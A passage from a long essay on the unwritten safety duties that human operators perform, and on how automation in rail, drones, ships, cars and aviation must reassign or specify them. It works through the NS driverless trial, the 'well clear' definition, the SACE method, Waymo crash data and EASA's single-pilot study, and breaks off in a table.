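The German Aerospace Center has studied drivers' tasks at each grade of automation. For GoA2, Brandenburger and Naumann report ratings of the abilities drivers need, based on a sample of 21. Dependability ranked first, followed by perseverance and far vision. Such ratings help with selecting and training drivers, but an engineer cannot learn from "far vision" what the driver is looking for.

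More recent work at the centre concerns the jobs that will remain. Naumann and Dreßler's *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail* describes workshops, surveys and user tests in which operating staff helped define the roles of a remote operator, who takes over when the automation fails, and an onboard attendant, who can drive the train from a tablet. Defining these roles assigns many duties to someone new, but a duty that nobody mentions in a workshop can still be lost. At GoA4 there is no attendant, so if the remote operator cannot fix a fault, a technician has to travel to the train. Naumann and Dreßler therefore think GoA4 will suit short trips first, such as those between a depot and a station.

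### Forty-nine driverless runs

The Dutch railway NS tested trips of this kind in 2025. It fitted a passenger train with automatic driving equipment and ran it without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede, 8 km apart. Between June and September the automation completed 49 runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver was on board and could take over at any time.

An observer recorded the number of interventions on each run. This could be a very good way to find hidden duties, because people intervene when they think the automation is not enough. Braakman and colleagues describe several reasons for interventions but do not give the total number, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

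The safety driver took over when the timetables of other trains did not match the plan. He also moved the train by hand when it lost track of its position or could not restart after an intermediate stop. Early in the trial, he also had to intervene when the train approached obstacles, until the engineers fixed problems with its collision avoidance system.

One failure relevant to the terminus example occurred when a run could not finish at its intended end point. The system failed to close the run properly and could not switch cabs. A driver who stops in the wrong place can still work out how to change ends. Engineers who specify this step therefore need to cover unusual arrivals as well as normal ones.

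People also did tasks that don't count as interventions. A driver checked and prepared the cab and confirmed the start of the journey. Somebody had to enter the train's number by hand after the automation switched on the cab, and test the brakes after two trains uncoupled. These tasks belong on the list of duties because a railway that removed the staff would have to reassign the tasks to someone or something else.

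Some of the equipment's limits point to further duties. Its cameras reliably detected a person about 50 metres ahead, far enough for the train to stop from about 34 km/h. From 80 km/h it would need 247 metres, and the line allows up to 125 km/h. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h where the train would otherwise go too fast, or adding detectors beside the track. The system also switches on only the sensors at the active cab. If the train set off in the opposite direction, these sensors would not cover the track ahead, although other equipment might still stop the train.

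The trial deliberately covered only normal operation without failures or emergencies, which the report calls "happy flow". All the runs were in daylight, and most were in dry weather. The total of 49 excludes runs that staff drove manually because of technical or operational restrictions. The trial was a reasonable first test of the technology, but it left out many of the situations where a driver's hidden duties matter most.

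### How complete and repeatable the lists are

Two analysts can study the same job and produce different lists. *Review of methods to identify the critical job-tasks*, which covers the emergency services, reports that there are no published guidelines for analysing a job's tasks and that no single method suits every purpose. *Cognitive Analyses for Interface Design Using Dual N-Back Tasks* notes that hierarchical task analysis can be hard to carry out. Analysts often settle their differences by discussion, as the researchers in Kenya did when deciding how much detail was enough, but the agreed list doesn't show how much they disagreed at first.

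It is better to keep the separate lists for a while, because the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst finds A duties, another finds B, and C duties appear on both lists. The estimated total is

N = A × B / C

If one analyst finds 20 duties, a second finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the analysts work independently and that every duty is equally easy to find. Both analysts will tend to miss the same hard-to-find duties, so more than five are probably missing.

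Operators' own lists can also have large gaps. *Are we under-utilizing the talents of primary care personnel?* used two-day focus groups in which clinic staff listed their tasks. The staff judged that most of the lists covered at least 85 percent of their work, but that the list for health technicians covered only about 60 percent.

Even the 85 percent target is low for a safety analysis. It allows 72 minutes of work in an eight-hour shift to go unlisted, while a driver needs only a second or two to notice that the platform is moving the wrong way. The staff also had to judge the lists from memory, so they could not allow for tasks they had forgotten.

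*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found that STPA was more effective than two older methods but took longer. The older methods were fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each part fails. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used the methods to identify safety requirements for software. Students who have just learned a method may not perform like experienced engineers, and the experiment did not test whether STPA finds duties that people perform. The result supports using STPA where a missed hazard could kill someone, and a quicker method elsewhere.

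### Removing staff in stages

A critic could say that these methods find only what operators remember or what happens while somebody is watching. For interviews and observation this is largely true. If a situation arises on a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| How often the situation arises | Chance of seeing it in 49 runs | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs |
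|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 99 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 run in 100 | 39 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.5 percent | 26 percent |

A railway can combine the methods and then remove its staff in stages. In the first stage, the driver still drives while the automation runs in the background and records what it would have done. Engineers investigate each case where the two differ. In the second, the automation drives and a safety driver stays on board. Later the railway might keep only an attendant, then only remote staff. It moves to the next stage once it has reassigned every duty on the list and found no new ones over enough runs.

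For each intervention, the log should record what the person noticed, what he did, what he expected to happen if he had not intervened, and whether the specification covers it. It should also include anything he did without touching the controls, such as calling the control room about a trespasser. Because the intervention prevented engineers from seeing whether the automation would have coped, they can then replay the situation in a simulator to find out.

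A safety driver can fail to notice missing duties. Brandenburger and Naumann report that drivers at GoA2 responded more slowly to unexpected critical events in the simulator than drivers at GoA1. A safety driver with even less to do may miss some events, and the log will then look as if nothing happened. The safety drivers in the Dutch trial also had special qualifications for test work. A railway looking for unwritten duties should include drivers who work the line every day, because they are more likely to have the habits it needs to find.

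The main advantage of staged removal is that someone is still there to deal with rare situations when they occur, though it does not make them occur any sooner. It is expensive because the railway pays for both the automation and the staff, and there is always pressure to end a stage early. At 20 runs a day, one train would take five months to complete 3,000 runs. Ten trains could do it in about two weeks, but they might all run in the same weather.

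Some hazards are too rare to show up in any trial of practical length. The Yokohama line had run without staff for 25 years before a train left in the wrong direction, so watching departures would almost certainly not have revealed the need to detect wrong-way movement. Asking how the controller would know which way the train was moving could have revealed that need before the first run.

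## Turning an operator's judgement into a requirement

Once a duty is on the list, engineers have to state it precisely enough to build and test a system that performs it. This is easy for wrong-way movement, where the train must brake if it moves more than, say, half a metre against the commanded direction. Other duties depend on a word such as "safe", "enough" or "clear", which an experienced person interprets case by case. Aviation engineers had to replace one of these words with numbers when drones began to share the sky with crewed aircraft.

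### From "well clear" to three numbers

US flight rules require everyone operating an aircraft to be vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The rules do not give a distance for "well clear", and with a pilot on board, its meaning depends on that pilot's ability, judgement and preferences, as Hardy, Jack and Hoffler explain in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*.

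A large drone's pilot sits on the ground and cannot look out of a window. Instead, a detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilot when to turn. Nobody can test whether such a system keeps the drone well clear until the phrase means something measurable. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, therefore worked out a definition with NASA, the Department of Defense and the FAA, and published it in 2017. A drone is no longer well clear when all three of these conditions hold at once:

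| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Modified tau, an estimate of the time until the aircraft are closest | 35 seconds or less |
| Predicted horizontal distance between them at that point | 4,000 feet or less |
| Present difference in height | 450 feet or less |

Tau comes from TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners. In its simplest form it is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. This works badly when they close slowly. A drone 3,000 feet behind another aircraft and gaining on it by 10 feet a second has a tau of 300 seconds, which looks safe, but a sudden turn by either could leave too little time to react. The modified version corrects this:

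τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c) if r is greater than D, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. Any aircraft within 4,000 feet therefore counts as having no time left, however slowly it approaches.

Modified tau has the opposite fault with fast aircraft that will pass far to one side, because it can fall below 35 seconds when there is no danger. The second condition removes these cases. Suppose that the other aircraft is x feet ahead of the drone and y feet to the side, and that these distances change by u and v feet a second. If both aircraft keep flying straight, they are closest after

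t = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

seconds, or now if the result is negative, and their distance at that point is √((x + ut)² + (y + vt)²).

A programmer can implement this definition directly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a similar well-clear check that was implemented in software and formally verified.

### One encounter

Suppose that a drone flying at 100 knots and a light aircraft flying at 137 knots are heading straight for each other, with a height difference of 300 feet. They close at 400 feet a second. The predicted horizontal distance is zero and the height difference is under 450 feet, so only modified tau matters. When they are 20,000 feet apart, it is

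(20,000² − 4,000²) / (20,000 × 400) = 48 seconds

and the drone is still well clear. If neither turns, modified tau reaches 35 seconds when they are about 15,060 feet apart, some 38 seconds before they would pass.

The drone has to act well before then. In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues use a simulated pilot whose delays are averages from experiments with people. The pilot takes 5 seconds to notice the alert and make a plan, 11 to agree it with air traffic control and 3 to send the command. The standard assumes the drone can turn at least 3 degrees a second. In this encounter, a turn of about 33 degrees is enough to put it on a course that will miss the other aircraft by 4,000 feet.

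| Event | Distance apart | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 27,000 feet | 66 seconds |
| Drone starts to turn, 19 seconds later | 19,400 feet | 46 seconds |
| Drone finishes its turn, 11 seconds later | 15,100 feet | 38 seconds |

The drone's sensors must therefore detect the light aircraft from more than 27,000 feet (8 km) away. This turns the duty to look out into a minimum radar range that a manufacturer can build to and a tester can measure.

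The definition also has some odd results. If the height difference were 500 feet instead of 300, the drone could fly directly over the light aircraft and still count as well clear throughout.

### How the committee chose the values

Collision risk was only one consideration in setting the boundary. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, report that a government research panel tuned two sets of values to the same level of risk, at which 1.5 percent of the encounters that crossed the boundary would become near mid-air collisions if neither aircraft tried to avoid the other. One set used 30 seconds and 6,000 feet, and the other 35 seconds and 4,000 feet.

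The RTCA committee first agreed on the 35-second set with a vertical limit of 700 feet. According to Inside GNSS's *RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules*, this set was the best at minimising urgent TCAS instructions to avoid a collision. But air traffic controllers accept a vertical separation of 500 feet between aircraft flying by instruments and those flying visually. A 700-foot limit would have classed this ordinary separation as a failure, and the final definition uses 450 feet. One principle Johnson and colleagues list is that a drone should not cause "excessive concern" to nearby pilots, so the numbers still depend partly on pilots' judgement of what is too close.

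Other values can work as well. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so the definition doesn't have to allow for TCAS in those encounters. Chen and colleagues tested four smaller definitions by simulating a million encounters for each of two groups of drones. For the slower group, they found no statistically significant difference in the risk of a near mid-air collision among the four, or between them and the original definition. They preferred a version with a horizontal limit of 2,200 feet and no time condition, because of how it alerted pilots. The simulations of slower drones assumed perfect sensors, so the results show only that the choice of boundary matters little when the aircraft's positions are known exactly.

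There are now several definitions of safe separation. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) still uses the original values for aircraft that broadcast their position and are flying between airports. For small drones, the research panel settled on 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, according to *safe separation defined*, a report by the pilots' association AOPA.

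### What the numbers leave out

The formulas treat positions as exact, although sensors only estimate them. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) makes this point about a simpler definition based on distance alone, and extends that definition to allow for uncertainty. The alerting software that Chen and colleagues used multiplies the horizontal limit by 1.52 to allow for it, which raises the limit from 4,000 feet to 6,080.

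The formulas also assume that both aircraft will fly straight on. In several of the simulated near-collisions that Chen and colleagues examined, the other aircraft manoeuvred close to the drone and left it no safe heading. The software then changed the advised turn direction several times while the drone was turning. A pilot looking out of the window can see an aircraft bank before its path changes, or recognise a crop-sprayer and expect it to turn at the end of the field, but the three conditions include neither clue.

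Near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together, the original values set off frequent alerts. In simulator experiments this made it harder for pilots to tell which aircraft they had to avoid, and they responded more slowly.

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) excludes small drones below 400 feet and the circuits that visual traffic flies around an airport. It also records that some committee members questioned whether the definition was usable and whether the system would be as safe as a pilot looking out. They were concerned that the committee had no formal safety analysis to guide it and no overall safety target from which to derive the detailed requirements. In response, the FAA commissioned a separate safety analysis. Passing every test in the standard therefore does not by itself show that a drone avoids other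 aircraft as well as a pilot does.

Regulators can also move part of the duty to somebody else. Under the proposal in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), drones flying mostly at low altitude, out of their operators' sight, would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft. They would not have it over crewed aircraft that broadcast their position or are taking off or landing, or in busy airspace or the most densely populated areas. Outside these exceptions, the pilot of an aircraft without a broadcasting device would have to spot the drone and give way. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed this proposal, and many raised practical objections. The final rule was still under review in early December 2026, days before its legal deadline of 7 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108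 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). If the proposal survives, its safety will depend on whether pilots can see a small drone in time, and a claim that they can needs as much evidence as any claim about a radar.

### Duties that the law leaves as a standard of conduct

Ships have no equivalent of the 4,000 feet. The international collision regulations of 1972 contain detailed rules on lights, signals and giving way, but under Rule 2, obeying them does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". For example, a moving ship is expected to keep clear of one at anchor, although the steering rules do not state this explicitly. Rule 2 also allows a crew to depart from the other rules when this is necessary to avoid immediate danger. Programming a ship to perform every specified manoeuvre perfectly would therefore not be enough to satisfy the regulations.

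A standard of conduct is useful because it covers situations nobody foresaw. After a collision, a court can hear from experienced mariners and decide what a good officer would have done in the same fog and tide. But the builder of an uncrewed ship needs to know this before the ship sails.

The International Maritime Organization adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and sets goals for designers to meet (Kei, *MASS Momentum*, 2026). Its first phase took effect on 1 July (Ramidi, *The MASS Code*), and a binding framework is due by 2032. The code covers how to carry out crew tasks such as firefighting (The News International, *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1*, 2026). This helps identify hidden duties, because a ship's crew does much more than steer. But the collision regulations apply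 to all vessels, so ships with no crew on board must still follow "the ordinary practice of seamen".

Britain has chosen a similar standard for cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The law already defines careless driving in similar terms, by what a competent and careful driver would do. Courts apply that definition to one driver on one occasion, while the Act makes it a target set in advance for a whole fleet. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

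A fleet could meet such a target on average and still neglect a particular duty. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 percent but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. They argue that the law should also apply the negligence test to a "computer driver" by asking whether it took the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The machine's behaviour would then have to meet the same standard as a human driver's, but testers would still have no number to measure it against.

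### The driver's other duties

The Act follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The Commissions separated the task of driving from a driver's other legal duties, which include insuring the vehicle, keeping it roadworthy, securing its load, making sure children wear seat belts, and stopping and reporting after an accident.

The Commissions then decided who should hold these duties. Some vehicles will drive themselves for part of a journey with a person on board who can take over. This person, whom the Commissions called the user-in-charge, keeps the other duties but is not prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, the people in it are only passengers, and a licensed operator is responsible for running it safely.

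This kind of reassignment was missing in Yokohama, where no company was clearly responsible for the whole train. The Commissions worked from the law, so their list covers assigned duties best. It would not include a bus driver's habit of waiting until an elderly passenger has sat down, unless a rule already required it.

An operator given a legal duty also needs the means to perform it. An operator responsible for seat belts needs a sensor or a camera to detect that a child has unfastened one. An operator can report an accident only if it knows that one has happened, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco misjudged what it had hit. Each legal duty on the list therefore needs its own technical requirement.

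### Whether skill can be put into rules

Some philosophers would say that writing those requirements is hopeless for the most skilled parts of a job. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts do not follow rules, even unconsciously. With his brother Stuart, he later described how a beginner starts with explicit rules and gradually stops needing them, until an expert simply sees what the situation calls for. In one of their examples, US Air Force instructors taught trainees to scan their instruments in a fixed order. Eye tracking showed that the instructors did not follow this order themselves, so an engineer who automated it would have reproduced the beginners' method rather than the experts'.

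The sociologist Harry Collins makes a narrower claim in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He accepts that machines can acquire bodily skills of the kind Polanyi described, such as balancing on a bicycle. Cycling in traffic is different because it depends on how local people expect one another to behave, which varies between places and changes over time. Collins thinks that people learn these expectations only by living in the society that shares them.

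A machine can learn behaviour that nobody has stated as a rule. Engineers train a neural network on many examples of driving, adjusting its internal values until its output is good enough. Dreyfus's main argument was against programs built from explicit rules, so it does not rule this out. He later accepted that networks avoid the need for rules, but doubted that they would generalise from their examples as people do. Driverless taxis now negotiate with other drivers in busy cities every day, which is strong evidence against the view that only people can learn to handle traffic. Collins's point still matters in a weaker form, because a car that has learned the habits of one city may misread those of another, and customs can change after its training ends.

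With machine learning, engineers can build a system without writing a rule for it to follow, but the safety case still needs a requirement to test the system against. Suppose engineers train a network on recordings of good train drivers and it behaves much as they do. Without a requirement, nobody can say whether a difference between the network and a driver is a fault, an improvement or a matter of taste.

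A requirement can often specify the result without describing the skill used to achieve it. The definition of well clear states how far apart aircraft must stay, and a radar, a trained network or a person could all meet it. It does not describe how a pilot notices a speck on the windscreen or senses that it is getting closer. Even if Dreyfus is right about how experts work, it does not follow that their duties are impossible to specify.

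The difficulty is greatest when people cannot state the result either, as with "the ordinary practice of seamen". Testers could then collect recorded situations, ask experienced officers what they would accept, and compare the machine's choices with their answers. If the officers agree on only 85 of 100 situations, those 85 make a usable test, and the other 15 show where the standard is unclear. Engineers must keep the test situations out of the training data, or the machine could pass by memorising the answers. Such a test covers only the situations collected, so it is weaker evidence than a measured distance, but it is much better than just asserting good seamanship in a safety case.

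### York's SACE method

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, published by the University of York, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a method for turning a broad duty into requirements that engineers can test. They note that conventional systems often rely on an operator to deal with unusual situations, so engineers have to analyse the surroundings more systematically when there is no operator.

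They first define where the system will operate, what it will do there and what it may meet. They break each task into steps and mark the points where the system has to make a decision. For each decision, they compare the real situation, the system's reading of it and the available choices. The driver who slows down for a crowded platform makes a decision that fits this analysis:

| Platform | System's reading | Choice | Outcome |
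|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Crowded | Slow down | Safe |
| Crowded | Crowded | Keep speed | Hazardous |
| Crowded | Not crowded | Keep speed | Hazardous |
| Not crowded | Crowded | Slow down | Short delay |

Next, the engineers write a "safe operating concept", which includes system-wide requirements for controlling these hazards. Hawkins and colleagues recommend writing requirements in fixed sentence patterns to avoid ambiguity. A requirement for the platform might be: "When the platform ahead is crowded, the train shall enter slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect a person on the track."

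The engineers still have to turn "slowly enough" into a number. Suppose the train detects a person 50 metres ahead, takes one second to respond and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs v + v²/2 metres to stop. This equals 50 when v is about 9, so the limit is roughly 33 km/h. They also have to define "crowded", perhaps as more than one person per square metre in the strip nearest the edge.

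Hawkins and colleagues use a similar example, in which a self-driving car must keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. Engineers can calculate the distance from the speed, the braking performance of both cars and the friction of the road. But they must check their assumptions about these values and record them in the safety case, so that anyone who later fits different brakes or tyres can see which requirement is affected. This would prevent the loss Koopman described in conventional cars, where a letter grade does not show what the analyst expected of the driver.

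The requirement for crowded platforms covers only part of what the driver does. He would also slow down for one man swaying near the edge of an almost empty platform. The engineers could write a second requirement for people who seem unsteady, train a network to recognise them and test it on recordings that drivers have judged. They could also remove the need for this judgement by making every train enter every platform at 33 km/h, or by fitting platform doors. Slower entry would delay passengers even at quiet stations.

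Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" before SACE is used, and they leave the legal and ethical questions to other guidance. They note that defining it can be extremely hard, partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job. An engineer can therefore use SACE to trace the 33 km/h limit back to a hazard and forward to a test, but the regulator still has to decide what number of people hit by trains is acceptable with that limit in place.

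## Whether removing operators makes a system less safe

Before approving an unstaffed train or a driverless car, a regulator needs to know whether it will be safer than the staffed version. The existence of hidden duties seems to settle the matter in four steps:

1. Operators perform safety duties that are missing from the documents and incident records.
2. Designers specify the replacement from those documents and records.
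3. The replacement therefore does not perform those duties.
4. The system therefore becomes less safe.

There is good evidence that operators, including metro drivers in Helsinki and the supervisors at Buncefield, perform hidden safety duties. It is much harder to say how many accidents they prevent, and NASA's estimate of pilots' interventions is not enough to determine the number.

Designers rely on the record more in some projects than in others. Designers who also analyse hazards and watch operators at work will miss fewer duties.

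An automated replacement can also happen to perform a duty its designers didn't know about. A train programmed to enter every station slowly will cope with a crowded platform, even if nobody told the engineer that drivers slow down for crowds. Other duties, such as a colleague checking that the driver is fit to work, stop mattering once there is no driver.

The argument's last step, that removing operators makes a system less safe, is its weakest. Operators also cause accidents, and eliminating their errors may prevent more accidents than are caused by losing the operators who would have caught some problems.

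### The break-even point

In the model of catches, hazardous events arise at a rate L, an operator catches a share p of them and a machine catches a share q. That model leaves out accidents that operators cause themselves, for example by driving too fast. If these happen at a rate H, automation is safer when

L(1 − q) < L(1 − p) + H

Suppose again that hazardous events occur once per 1,000 hours and operators catch 99.9 percent of them, which leaves one accident per million hours. If operators also cause five accidents per million hours, the total is six. A machine is at least as safe if it misses no more than six hazardous events in 1,000, so the break-even value of q is 0.994. At that level, the machine misses six times as many hazardous events as the operators do.

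Rearranging the formula gives the break-even value as p − H/L, so the more accidents operators cause, the worse the machine can be at catching hazards:

| Accidents operators cause, per million hours | All accidents with operators, per million hours | Share the machine must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.979 |

The same sum gives the share of hazardous events that hidden duties can cover before automation makes the system less safe. Suppose a machine handles every event in its specification perfectly and misses every event outside it. With H at five per million hours, the system is as safe as before if hidden duties cover 0.6 percent of hazardous events, or one event every 167,000 hours. Few operators would see such an event in their careers. Even if the specification covered 99 percent of hazardous events, the system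 would be less safe than before.

Machines cause accidents too, as when the Yokohama train drove itself into the buffers. If the machine causes two accidents per million hours, the share of hazardous events it has to catch rises from 99.4 to 99.6 percent. The formula treats every accident as equally bad, so it can't be used to compare many small collisions with one disaster.

Statistics on human error are a poor guide to H. In 2015 NHTSA assigned the "critical reason" for 94 percent of the crashes in a national sample to drivers, but warned against reading this as the cause of the crash. Crashes in which the driver created the danger belong in H, but the 94 percent also includes crashes in which the driver failed to cope with a danger that arose elsewhere. Those belong in L(1 − p), because a machine might fail to cope with the same danger.

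A regulator doesn't need to separate the two, because the accident record gives their sum and, after enough driving without operators, the machine's accident rate. Where accidents are common, counting them can settle whether automation is safer overall, even if nobody has identified any hidden duties. Counting enough of them would take too long where accidents are very rare.

### Metros without staff

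Unstaffed urban railways have the longest record. Kobe's Port Liner opened in 1981 and the Lille metro in 1983. By March 2018, the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. Such lines have had few serious accidents, but the one in Yokohama was not the only one. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people.

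A driver can prevent a train from moving the wrong way but can also cause it to do so. In one of the worst collisions on an automated line, in Kuala Lumpur in May 2021, an empty train under manual control collided head-on with an automatic train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. Malaysia's transport ministry blamed the driver of the empty train, who had set off in the wrong direction.

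These railways combine driverless trains with many other safety measures. Their tracks run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, without level crossings. Paris fitted platform doors along Line 1 before converting it to unstaffed trains in 2011 and 2012. Nuremberg's unstaffed lines have no platform doors, so sensors in stations detect people on the track. Control-centre staff watch cameras and answer passengers, and other staff travel around the line.

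A platform door does part of the driver's job better than the driver could. A train entering a station at 60 km/h and slowing by 1 metre per second every second needs about 140 metres to stop. If someone falls onto the track 50 metres ahead, the train will hit them even if the driver is perfectly alert. The door keeps people off the track, which lowers L and leaves fewer dangerous situations for anyone to catch.

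Platform doors would work just as well with a driver on the train. In Seoul, where the trains had drivers, platform doors were associated with an 89 percent fall in suicides at stations, according to a 2016 study in the *Journal of Affective Disorders*. New lines often get doors and automation together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their good safety record. A fair test of removing the driver would compare staffed and unstaffed lines of similar age that both have doors and fenced track.

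The metros are therefore strong evidence that a railway can run safely without staff on board if its owner rebuilds it to remove most of the hazards the staff used to watch for, but much weaker evidence about a rural line with level crossings and livestock.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are a harder test because city streets cannot be fenced off. A 2025 comparison by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

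The crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage came from Waymo. The comparison group was human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes that injured someone and fewer that set off an airbag, each by roughly 80 percent. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85 percent lower, although that figure is based on very few Waymo crashes.

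Kusano and colleagues also divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did, and 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. They did not have significantly more crashes of any type. By September 2025, Waymo was reporting similar reductions on its website over 127 million miles.

Critics object, among other things, that the researchers worked for Waymo, which had an interest in the result. But the crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat most of the calculation.

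The human figures also include an upward adjustment for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. It is reasonable to object to this adjustment, but removing it doesn't change the conclusion. The human rate would be about a third lower, and an 80 percent reduction would become about 70 percent.

Another objection is that average drivers set too low a standard, since they include drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models alone, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage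 claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Neither study compares Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers, who would be closer to Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

Deaths are harder to compare. In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than American drivers. The peer-reviewed comparison covered about a fifth of that distance. Koopman is right to press this point, because a fleet could have far fewer minor injuries and still fail badly in some rare situation.

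The results also come from a service whose cars mostly kept to city streets in places with mild winters, and whose remote staff could help when the software was unsure. Even so, the evidence on injury crashes is strong. Waymo's cars lost some of the things drivers do for safety, but they gained much more from faster reactions and constant attention.

A crash comparison misses some failures to perform hidden duties. A car that passes a stopped school bus or delays a fire engine without hitting anyone does not add to the injury count. A company's cars can therefore have a much better crash record than human drivers while the company still needs to restore safety duties that those drivers performed.

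### The European study of one pilot awake

The case for caution is strongest in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps (extended minimum-crew operations). Long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal could reduce the number of pilots needed. A later step would be to have one pilot for the whole flight.

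The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) first describes how two pilots now coordinate the flight, control the aircraft's movement, manage its path and deal with contingencies. It then examines what would change in 25 scenarios, from a planned handover to an engine failure, with one pilot at the controls for up to two and a half hours.

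#### What the second pilot does

The second pilot contributes in several ways just by being there, such as by noticing that a colleague is unwell. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to detect a subtle incapacitation, and about 90 seconds on average. A pilot might notice closing eyes, sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd input, and can then ask the colleague a question. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that could measure every aspect of incapacitation. Brain and heart sensors may work better than cameras, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them.

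Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapses at a random moment, the average wait until the next visit is seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague takes to notice. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

A second pilot also lets the first leave the seat. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, about as long as the other pilot would be asleep. On waking, that pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes, a state called sleep inertia. If the first pilot cannot wait for the grogginess to pass, the aircraft is left to someone who is not fully awake. Covering toilet breaks is unlikely to appear in any description of the second pilot's job, but someone still has to do it.

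Pilots also check each other's decisions and actions. Software could do this for some predictable tasks. Zon and Roelen concluded that current technology could not do it for all of them, so a lone pilot would have to check his own work.

Accident records understate how often these duties matter. Medical incapacitation in flight occurs less than once per million flight hours. But *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which European pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours. The survey did not define the term, and many answers probably refer to tiredness. But if a pilot keeps a drowsy colleague alert by starting a conversation, that is unlikely to appear in any accident record.

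Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite American figures from the 1980s. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a lone pilot who fainted and regained consciousness might never have entered the records. They are also more relevant to flights with one pilot on board than to flights where a second pilot is asleep nearby.

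#### The simulator experiments

The project ran two experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the one on decisions and workload. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) reports the one on sleep and fatigue.

| | Decisions and workload | Sleep and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Airbus A350 | Airbus A320 |
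| Crews | 9 | 5, half the number planned |
| Resting pilot | Captain, awake outside the simulator | First officer, allowed to sleep in the cockpit |
| Events | A passenger falls ill; two hydraulic systems fail | An airport closes, then an engine catches fire |
| Comparison | No runs with both pilots on duty throughout | Three crews interrupted during the rest, two tested after it |

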